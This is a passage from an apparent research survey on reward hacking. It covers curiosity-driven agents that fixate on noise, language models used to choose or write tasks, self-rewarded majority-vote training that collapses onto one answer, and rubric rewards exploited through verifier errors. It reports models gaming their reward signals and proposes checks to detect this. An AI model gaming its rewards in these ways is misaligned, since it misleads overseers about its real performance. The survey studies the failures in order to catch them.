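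Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity aligns with the game score because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the result depends on the games and may not carry over to environments that nobody designed for exploration. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

An unpredictable screen can trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Suppose the agent's squared error in a corridor starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit, while a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction for the screen is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. After two visits, the corridor's error has fallen to 0.20, so the agent gets more reward from watching the screen.

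| Visit | Error in corridor | Error at screen | Learning progress in corridor | Learning progress at screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for novelty soon gets more reward from watching a screen of random images than from exploring a corridor, because the images stay unpredictable after the corridor has become familiar. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in a three-dimensional maze with a television that the agent could control, and concluded that an agent that creates its own randomness can reward itself without making progress.

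Better features do not necessarily help. Features that track only what the agent can affect should filter out leaves blowing in the wind, for example, but they would not filter out a television that changes picture at the agent's command. Burda and colleagues note that such features may also omit important things outside the agent's immediate control.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its reward while learning nothing of value. The agent can do this without anyone tampering with the score, because the formula itself rewards noise.

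### Rewarding learning progress

The standard solution is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, not for the error itself, as in the last two columns of the table. The screen then earns the agent no reward, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both rewarding prediction error as a form of curiosity and this solution in 1991. Researchers are still refining the solution. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), for example, proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement in the agent's model and draws on findings from neuroscience.

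Learning progress is hard to measure in practice because an agent usually compares its error on one observation before and after a single small update, and that difference is noisy. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the agent has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. For the screen in the table, a good critic would estimate 0.25, so the reward would be zero from the start.

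Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events. It produced a more accurate model of that world in less time than rewards based on raw prediction error, on how rarely the agent had visited a place, or on Random Network Distillation, which measures how badly one network imitates a second, fixed network. They chose a minimal setting so that any difference would come from the reward, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about richer environments.

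The critic's estimate also depends on the agent. Bhaskara and Wang point out that it includes any error this particular model cannot reduce, which they regard as an efficient use of a limited model. An overseer may see this as a problem, since a small model could treat a real but difficult pattern as noise and stop looking at it.

A more basic limit of learning progress is that trivial things can be learnable. *BAMDP Shaping* describes an alternative reward under which an agent would ignore a television flipping between a few preset pictures but could stay forever in front of one that kept showing new ones. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, imagine an agent that spends all its time arranging silverware in slightly new ways. It makes progress on every arrangement, so a measure of learning progress would not direct it to other tasks.

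### Using a language model to filter tasks

Zhang and colleagues argue that every attempt to put interestingness into a formula has failed because systems that optimise the formula find output that scores well without being interesting, such as many superficially different but trivial solutions to a problem. They propose using a language model instead, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, and the model has learned from that writing.

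The OMNI system gives each task a weight based on learning progress, which it measures as the recent change in the agent's success rate. OMNI then prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that differed only in quantity, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent's learning progress were the same on all 105 feasible tasks, the interesting ones would get 14% of the training without the filter and more than 99% with a filter that labelled every task correctly.

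The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks by learning progress alone and with choosing them uniformly at random. They repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in a simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
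| Crafter, all 105 feasible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more tasks even when the count included the boring ones, which it mostly skipped. In Crafter and BabyAI, the learning-progress control differs from OMNI only in the filter, so the filter is a convincing explanation for the gain.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The language model GPT-4 invented OMNI's tasks and was told to make them learnable as well as interesting, while the control added random tasks, most of which were too difficult. Much of the gap between 13 and 2 may therefore come from choosing easier tasks.

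Zhang and colleagues also built an "oracle", a filter designed to give the right labels, and found that OMNI performed almost as well with the language model as with the oracle. But the researchers decided what counted as boring, and in Crafter their main rule was that repeats are boring. The model also handled two other kinds of boring task: combinations of existing tasks, and synonyms such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". These tests show that the model can recognise obvious redundancy, but not whether it can recognise a worthwhile problem among many that are all different.

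### When the model also writes the tasks

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gave language models much more control. One model proposes a task for a simulated robot after seeing similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward function and a separate check for success. Another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. The robot trains on the tasks that remain.

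The researchers compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that had no model of interestingness. They first ran all three without training any robots, assuming that every task was solvable, and measured how widely the tasks spread across a two-dimensional map of their descriptions and code. The full system covered more of the map. They report the difference as significant at *p* < 0.05, but each system had only three runs. If each run counts once, an exact version of their test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.05, even if every run of one system beats every run of the other. The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

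They then ran each system five times with real training. The full system scored higher on both ANNECS, the count of new tasks created and solved, and the modified count, which includes only tasks that a language model labels as interesting.

For the full system, the two counts were identical. Faldor and colleagues take this to mean that every task the robots learned was interesting. It could equally mean that the extra condition was redundant, because a language model had already removed the tasks it found dull. The result on plain ANNECS is therefore better evidence.

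Both counts still depend on the success checks that the language model wrote. Fifty people watched videos of the robots and judged whether they had completed their tasks. These judgments agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. The published code shows one way they can differ. In one task, the robot has to push a ball across a bridge of moving segments and reach a platform 3 metres square. The code counts the robot as having arrived only if it is within 0.25 metres of the platform's centre, so a robot standing a metre from the centre has completed the task as described but fails the check.

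This mistake makes the test too strict, which is fairly harmless, but a similar mistake could make a test too easy. Faldor and colleagues consider the success check less open to reward hacking than the reward function because the robot does not train on it. However, keeping the check out of training does not correct errors made by the model that wrote it.

Asking for interesting tasks was not enough by itself. In a single run, the researchers removed the request for learnable tasks from the prompt and kept the request for interesting ones. The robots learned none of the tasks, compared with 16 in a run of the full system.

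### Whether a language model can be exploited too

Zhang and colleagues expect any model, including a language model, to reveal flaws once a system optimises against it, in line with Goodhart's law. Their example is training a task generator to produce whatever the model labels interesting. After enough training, that label might no longer be good evidence that a task is interesting.

Neither study tested how well the model of interestingness works when another system is trained to satisfy it. In both, the language models stayed fixed, and the robots or game characters earned rewards for completing tasks, not for satisfying the model of interestingness. The task generator could see which earlier tasks had passed, but it was not trained on the model's judgments. The model of interestingness therefore faced little optimization pressure, and its good performance does not show how well it would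 work under more. A fair test would train the generator on the model's judgments and have people rate the tasks at intervals, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked a proxy score against a separate measure.

A criterion is also harder to inspect when it is applied by a language model instead of a formula. With novelty search, an overseer who has the archive can recalculate any score by hand. With OMNI-EPIC, anyone can read the prompt, which calls for tasks that are novel, useful according to humans, or surprising, but the model interprets those words case by case.

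Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of the model's choices and retraining it on them as often as needed. This would bring in new outside judgments, but the result would be a learned model of human preferences, with the usual weaknesses of such models.

### Curiosity in an artificial world

Researchers still use formulas alongside language models. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) searched for unusual behaviour in Flow-Lenia, a grid on which simulated matter moves according to local rules and never appears or disappears. Different patches of matter can carry different rules, so patterns can compete, merge and mutate.

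The search sets its own goals within limits that people chose. The researchers described each simulation with seven numbers: its evolutionary activity, the size of its compressed video file, and how evenly matter was spread at five scales. The search picks a random combination of these numbers as a goal, finds the past simulation that came closest to it, randomly alters that simulation's settings and reruns it.

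Michel and colleagues divided the range of each of the seven numbers into five parts, which gives 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations, though many may be impossible. The curiosity-driven search reached 576 of them, and random search reached 205. The simulations from the curiosity-driven search were also further apart on average (0.874 against 0.476).

This comparison uses the same seven numbers that the search was trying to vary, so it is not an independent check. It shows that the search varies those numbers more effectively than random search does. People had to watch the videos to judge whether the results were interesting. The researchers saw large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones, and clusters that resembled colonies of bacteria. They also judged that the most interesting simulations were balanced across several measures rather than highest on any one of them.

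That observation favours searching for variety rather than a maximum. Chaotic motion compresses poorly, so a search for the largest video file would probably end in something like a noisy TV. A search that tries to cover the whole range still finds chaos, but only as one kind of result among many.

The seven numbers also failed to capture some differences between simulations. The researchers reran 40 varied simulations on grids up to six times as wide, for up to 32 times as long. On the largest grids, some produced coherent structures bigger than an entire original grid. Yet the coarsest measures of how matter was spread were almost the same for every simulation, and the values became even closer as the grids grew. A search guided by those measures alone would have had little basis for choosing between large simulations.

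Michel and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep scientists involved. In their method, people choose the measures, look through the results with a visual tool and redesign the measures for the next search. Such searches can stall by returning repeatedly to the same few past results, a known weakness that Michel and colleagues did not investigate.

### Checks for each failure

An overseer who sees only a rising score cannot tell whether a failure has occurred, or which one, but a different check can reveal each failure.

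| Failure | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing noise | An agent stays in front of a random screen | Repeat the same action from the same starting point and see whether the result varies |
| Trivial variation | A robot ends at yet another spot in the empty space outside the maze | Show people a random sample of the new finds without their scores |
| Blindness | A final position says nothing about the route | Measure something that the description leaves out |

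The check for noise is the easiest to automate, at least in a simulation that can return to an earlier state. It doesn't require anyone to judge what is worthwhile. But randomness alone doesn't prove there is a problem, because an agent may have good reason to study a partly random process.

Identifying trivial variation requires a judgment of value, but the 50 participants in the study were asked only whether the robot had succeeded. A random sample matters for this judgment because researchers tend to display their most striking results. Faldor and colleagues, for instance, hand-picked the tasks they used to illustrate their system's variety.

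Blindness is the hardest to check for, because someone has to suspect what is missing before they can measure it. Raw records help, since people can apply a new measure to an old run. Saved videos of the Flow-Lenia simulations let people notice structures that no one had thought to measure. A list of final positions, by contrast, would not show how a robot had crossed the maze.

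## Experiments on language models rewarded by their own judgments

The language models that filtered tasks in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC stayed fixed, and no system trained on their verdicts. Other experiments train a language model on its own verdicts. In the simplest method, the model answers a question several times, and if most of its answers match, training rewards it for giving that answer. Nobody has to supply correct answers, so the method suits problems that people cannot solve or cannot afford to label.

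### Agreement as the criterion

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this method self-rewarded training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a small batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
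4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

People wrote the fixed rule that rewards agreement, but the model generates the labels from its current answers, so the labels change as the model does.

Suppose the question is what a shirt cost before a 20% discount brought it down to £80. The right answer is £100. In eight attempts, the model answers £96 four times (by adding 20% to £80), £100 three times and £64 once. The most common answer, £96, becomes the label, so the four attempts that gave it get a reward of 1 and the three correct attempts get 0. The table assumes that each update doubles the odds of the majority answer.

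| Updates | £96 (wrong) | £100 (right) | £64 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 89% | 8% | 3% |

The average reward equals the share of attempts that answer £96, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 37.5% to 8%. If £100 had been the majority answer at the start, the same updates would have raised both the reward and accuracy.

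### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. At its peak, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it worked about as well as training on correct answers.

On DAPO, the third and largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the self-assigned reward. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. The criterion rewards agreement between answers, so identical answers earn the maximum reward.

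In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every problem and received the full reward.

The researchers published two of the model's attempts. One problem asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model's working included the right formula. In both attempts, the model then gave 0 as its final answer. These examples show that the model could still solve some problems it was answering wrongly, but two examples are too few to show how often its working stayed correct.

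A year earlier, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded by majority vote could earn that reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their alternative, CoVo, also uses the steps of each attempt. It measures which candidate final answer the model finds most likely at each step, and rewards attempts whose steps consistently favour the answer they end with. An attempt whose steps favour 68.4 but which answers 0 would score badly, provided some other attempts still answered 68.4. If every attempt answers 0, there is no other answer to compare, and CoVo's formula gives them all the maximum consistency score. CoVo includes a separate bonus for exploration, partly to keep the answers varied.

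Better tuning delays the collapse but does not seem to prevent it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, varying settings such as batch size and temperature. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The kind of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

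### Why the first majority tends to win

He and colleagues also give a theorem about training on a single problem. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. An update that went all the way to the best policy under this penalty would change *p* to

*p′* = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

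This multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^(1/β), which is 2 in the shirt example. According to the theorem, *p* converges to 1, so the model ends up giving only the answer that had the majority at the start. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises *p*.

Those assumptions are not quite enough to guarantee the conclusion. Real updates go only part of the way, so *p* could keep rising by ever smaller amounts and level off at 0.9. The conclusion also requires that the updates not shrink too fast.

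The tendency appears in experiments. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. However, the test used a reward based on confidence rather than majority vote.

### How wrong labels can cancel out

Models normally train on many problems at once, and every problem changes the same parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that a wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch.

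They compared the updates that majority labels and correct labels produce from the same attempts by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested.

The explanation is that errors specific to one problem push the model in unrelated directions, while correct labels push it in a shared direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to 100 times the size of one if they are aligned, but only about 10 times if they are unrelated. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some correct rewards, either at random or by a shared rule based on response length.

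| Rewards reversed (approximate) | Cosine, random reversal | Cosine, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(The correction for noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Random errors barely changed the direction of the update, even at 30%, but the same number of errors from a shared rule eventually reversed it. By this account, the wrong label of £96 matters little if it is a one-off mistake, but if the model makes the same one on every discount problem, the wrong labels reinforce one another.

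This is strong evidence about single updates but weaker evidence about long training. The main comparison left out problems on which every attempt was wrong. A model learns nothing from correct labels on those problems, but a majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer.

The training runs also stopped at step 20. By then the model had seen about 5,000 problems (256 per step), whereas accuracy in the DAPO experiment peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy had already grown from 0.09 to 0.15. Training on correct labels also gave better results on 500 separate problems, where the majority answer out of 64 was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% after training on majority labels and 74.7% before training.

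### What decides between learning and collapse

How much majority voting helps depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues found that it helped only models specialised in mathematics, but Llama-3.2-3B, a general-purpose model, also improved after they trained it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. It improved more if they had also trained it on mathematical text.

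Training on more problems can also, unexpectedly, lead to reward hacking. He et al. found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but that sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this as a race between two processes. The model gradually settles on a majority answer for each problem, while every problem pushes on any parameter that moves all the answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

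A problem stops amplifying the shared preference once its own answer is settled. In Ding's simplest model, which has two possible answers and three attempts per problem, this happens when the leading answer reaches a probability of about 79%. With *N* problems, each gets only 1/*N* of the training and settles more slowly, which gives the shared preference longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

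*N*꜀ = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)])

problems. Here δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer. *F*(*a*) is how fast a problem settles at its initial confidence *a*, and *F*\* is the fastest it can settle. In simulations where λ was 0.1 and each leading answer began at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ cuts it to about a quarter, and a less certain starting model also lowers it.

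Ding tested the mechanism on a small network whose task was to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. In runs that collapsed, the reward went to 1 while accuracy fell to chance. A version of the network with no shared direction never collapsed, but adding one back made it collapse. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse, at least in small networks.

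The theory is less reliable for forecasting. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases. Nearly all the errors were collapses that the theory had not predicted, so a developer could not use it to certify a run as safe.

Ding's result seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh, varied problems so that errors cancel, but both can be right over different periods. Variety makes each update more accurate, but a small shared bias can still build up over hundreds of updates. Wilson and colleagues found slight evidence of such a bias, as errors in successive updates added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A small set of problems avoids this build-up, though the model may quickly settle on wrong answers to some of them.

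### Paying the model to disagree

One remedy is exploration, which here means a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large the bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight attempts agree and one differs. Each of the seven earns 1 and the other earns 0. Each attempt also gets a bonus of −*c* ln(*n*/8), where *n* is the number of attempts that gave its answer. This bonus is 2.08*c* for the lone answer and 0.13*c* for each of the others. The lone answer has the higher total reward if 1.95*c* is greater than 1, so *c* must exceed 0.514.

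More generally, they find that weak exploration always ends in collapse, strong exploration keeps the answers spread out, and in between the result depends on where the model starts. A common training algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group, and a bonus added after that division has to be about two to three times as large as one added before it.

The experiment used 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed onto a single answer for between 66% and 79% of the tracked problems after 200 steps. With a bonus of *c* = 0.6, added before the division, this happened for at most 2% of them.

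The bonus preserved correct answers but did little to make them more common. At least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it. But a single attempt was correct only 36.5% of the time with the bonus, compared with 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a problem considered alone, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by popularity. In the shirt example, £96 would stay more popular than £100, but £100 could still be found among the model's answers.

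A separate scoring model then picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem. It picked a correct attempt on 60.3% of problems for the model before self-rewarded training, compared with 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. Self-rewarded training was therefore unnecessary on these deliberately difficult problems when a good selector was available.

### Models that grade in words

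Essays and advice have no final answer to count, so a model that trains on its own judgment of them has to grade them in words, as self-rewarding language models do. Rubrics written by models break these judgments into separate items. A grader's biases are more dangerous than its occasional mistakes, because a bias toward long answers, for example, produces the same error on every prompt. When Wilson and colleagues rewarded length alone, the update pointed away from the correct direction, with a cosine of −0.42.

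Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a grader on its own verdicts. The grader reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. It does this eight times per pair. A vote for the first answer counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1. The system adds the average vote to the average of the labels it gave that pair earlier, and the sign of the total is the new label. For example, if the votes split five to three for the first answer, their average is −0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, their average is +0.33. The total is +0.08, so the new label is +1, which favors the second answer.

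This memory of earlier labels slows sudden changes, but the same model produced those labels, so a lasting bias would affect them too. The system also gives a small bonus to critiques that resemble the others, which rewards conformity as well as accuracy.

The researchers tested the grader on five benchmarks whose labels it had not written. The table gives average accuracy for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

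| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on supplied labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The gains are modest but appear at both model sizes. Majority-vote training raised the larger model's average but lowered its accuracy on one benchmark from 78.8% to 74.2%.

Liang and colleagues also report less position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. On a benchmark that counts a verdict as correct only if it is right with the answers in both orders, the smaller model's score rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, and the larger model's from 54.3% to 56.9%.

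Swapping the order cannot reveal a bias towards the grader's own output, because a grader that always prefers its own answer picks it in either order. The benchmarks do not measure this bias either, since they test whether the grader can judge other models' answers. A direct test would pair the grader's answers with answers from people or other models, then compare the grader's choices with those of people who don't know who wrote each answer. If people preferred the grader's answer in 50% of pairs and the grader did so in 65%, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the bias.

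### What a rising reward can hide

An overseer who watched only the reward would see it rise during genuine learning and again during collapse. A sudden jump in the reward, as in the DAPO experiment, is a warning sign, but some runs decline gradually.

Counting the different final answers across problems would expose a model that always answers 0, but it can miss a collapse in which the answers vary. Ding added a bonus for an even mix of answers across the batch. The network's answers stayed balanced and it became confident in them, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

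| Measure | Genuine learning | Same answer to everything | Varied answers unrelated to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement reward | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Variety of answers across problems | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Accuracy on separate problems with known answers | Rises | Falls | Falls |

Developers can detect both collapses by testing the model on problems that it never trains on and whose answers people already know. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on a small set of such problems reliably indicated when to stop training. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline. Developers who use the set to choose a stopping point need a second set to measure the result, because they chose the model for its high score on the first.

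In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the model's ability. For majority voting, this means checking how often the labels are right. Wrong labels can be an early warning while the model's accuracy is still rising, especially if many contain the same mistake.

Both checks require known answers, which may exist only for easier problems than the ones the developers care about. Easier problems are enough to catch a model that answers 0 to everything, since it fails those too, but they would not reveal a shared mistake that appears only on problems nobody has solved.

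## Experiments on rubrics used as rewards

Developers often use rubrics to train models on tasks such as writing essays and giving medical advice. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns those decisions into a reward. A model trained on these rewards can exploit both the verifier's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

### From a checklist to a reward

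Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets *gᵢ* to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = [Σ *wᵢgᵢ* (positive weights) + Σ |*wᵢ*|(1 − *gᵢ*) (negative weights)] / Σ |*wᵢ*| (all weights)

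Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | No | 2 |

The answer earns 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. Adding clear instructions for using a thermometer would raise the reward to 1.0. A vague remark about thermometers would also earn the full reward if the verifier accepted it. Adding ten paragraphs about other illnesses would not lower the reward, because no criterion covers length or relevance.

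The training algorithm usually compares several answers to the same prompt, so a criterion that all or none of them meet does not affect what the model learns.

Rubrics can be written by people, by another model, or by the model being trained. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Developers can have another model write them by prompting a strong model or by training a generator on outside labels such as human preferences. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, rubrics from a prompted model inherit that model's limits, and training a generator depends on the supply of labels.

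### Exploiting the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using fixed rubrics from an automatically generated collection. They ran the training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

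The researchers then measured how much of the model's recent improvement was false. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the verifier newly accepts criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 30%.

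| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. Versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak verifier, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The 65% rate covers only recent changes, so it does not mean that 65% of all accepted criteria were false. It would also rise if real improvements became rarer while false ones continued at the same pace. But HealthBench scores suggest that the answers themselves got worse. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

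The rates under the strong verifier are harder to interpret because some of the apparent exploitation may be grading errors by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts, the strong verifier and the panel members all scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false acceptances into three types:

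- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things, and the verifier accepts an answer that provides only some of them.
- Implicit content (34.6%): the verifier gives credit for something that the answer never states.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the verifier accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, and the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics. But language models also described and sorted the errors, so the similar mix may partly reflect how those models classify them.

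### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the strong verifier, then had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

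| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

An imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible explanation for the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. The researchers did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

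The judges without a rubric also had some criteria. They were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This may have increased their preference for the original model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. Training raised the coverage score by five points but lowered a score for appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. One judge model picked the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs when given no rubric, and a judge from another model family picked them in nearly all. The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. Its reply to a message about a baby's fever was over 10,000 characters long and failed both criteria that physicians had set.

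### The self-internalization gap

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model being trained. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

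gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the model already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

This is a useful target because the model does much better when it can read the rubric. The panel scored the original model at 0.75 on medical questions when the model's instructions included the rubric. Training with the weak verifier never raised the model's score above 0.38 when its instructions didn't include the rubric.

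In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

But the gap cannot show what the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who were not given the rubric preferred the original model.

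### When the model writes its own rubric

The model in these experiments neither wrote its rubrics nor saw them during training. The verifier's errors should carry over to self-written rubrics, because a model still has to decide whether each criterion applies. Self-written rubrics should also omit criteria, but how much they omit is harder to predict. A model that writes its own criteria could add a penalty for padding, or it could leave one out because padding is easy.

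The self-internalization gap would be less useful. If a model writes the criterion "answers in sentences", it would give much the same answer with or without that criterion, so the gap would be close to zero from the start.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a model to write a rubric first and then an answer. They recognised that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria has an incentive to write only a few easy ones. Their reward therefore has three parts:

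- Agreement with a reference rubric from a synthetic dataset (weight 0.3).
- Agreement with the model's own rubric (weight 0.5).
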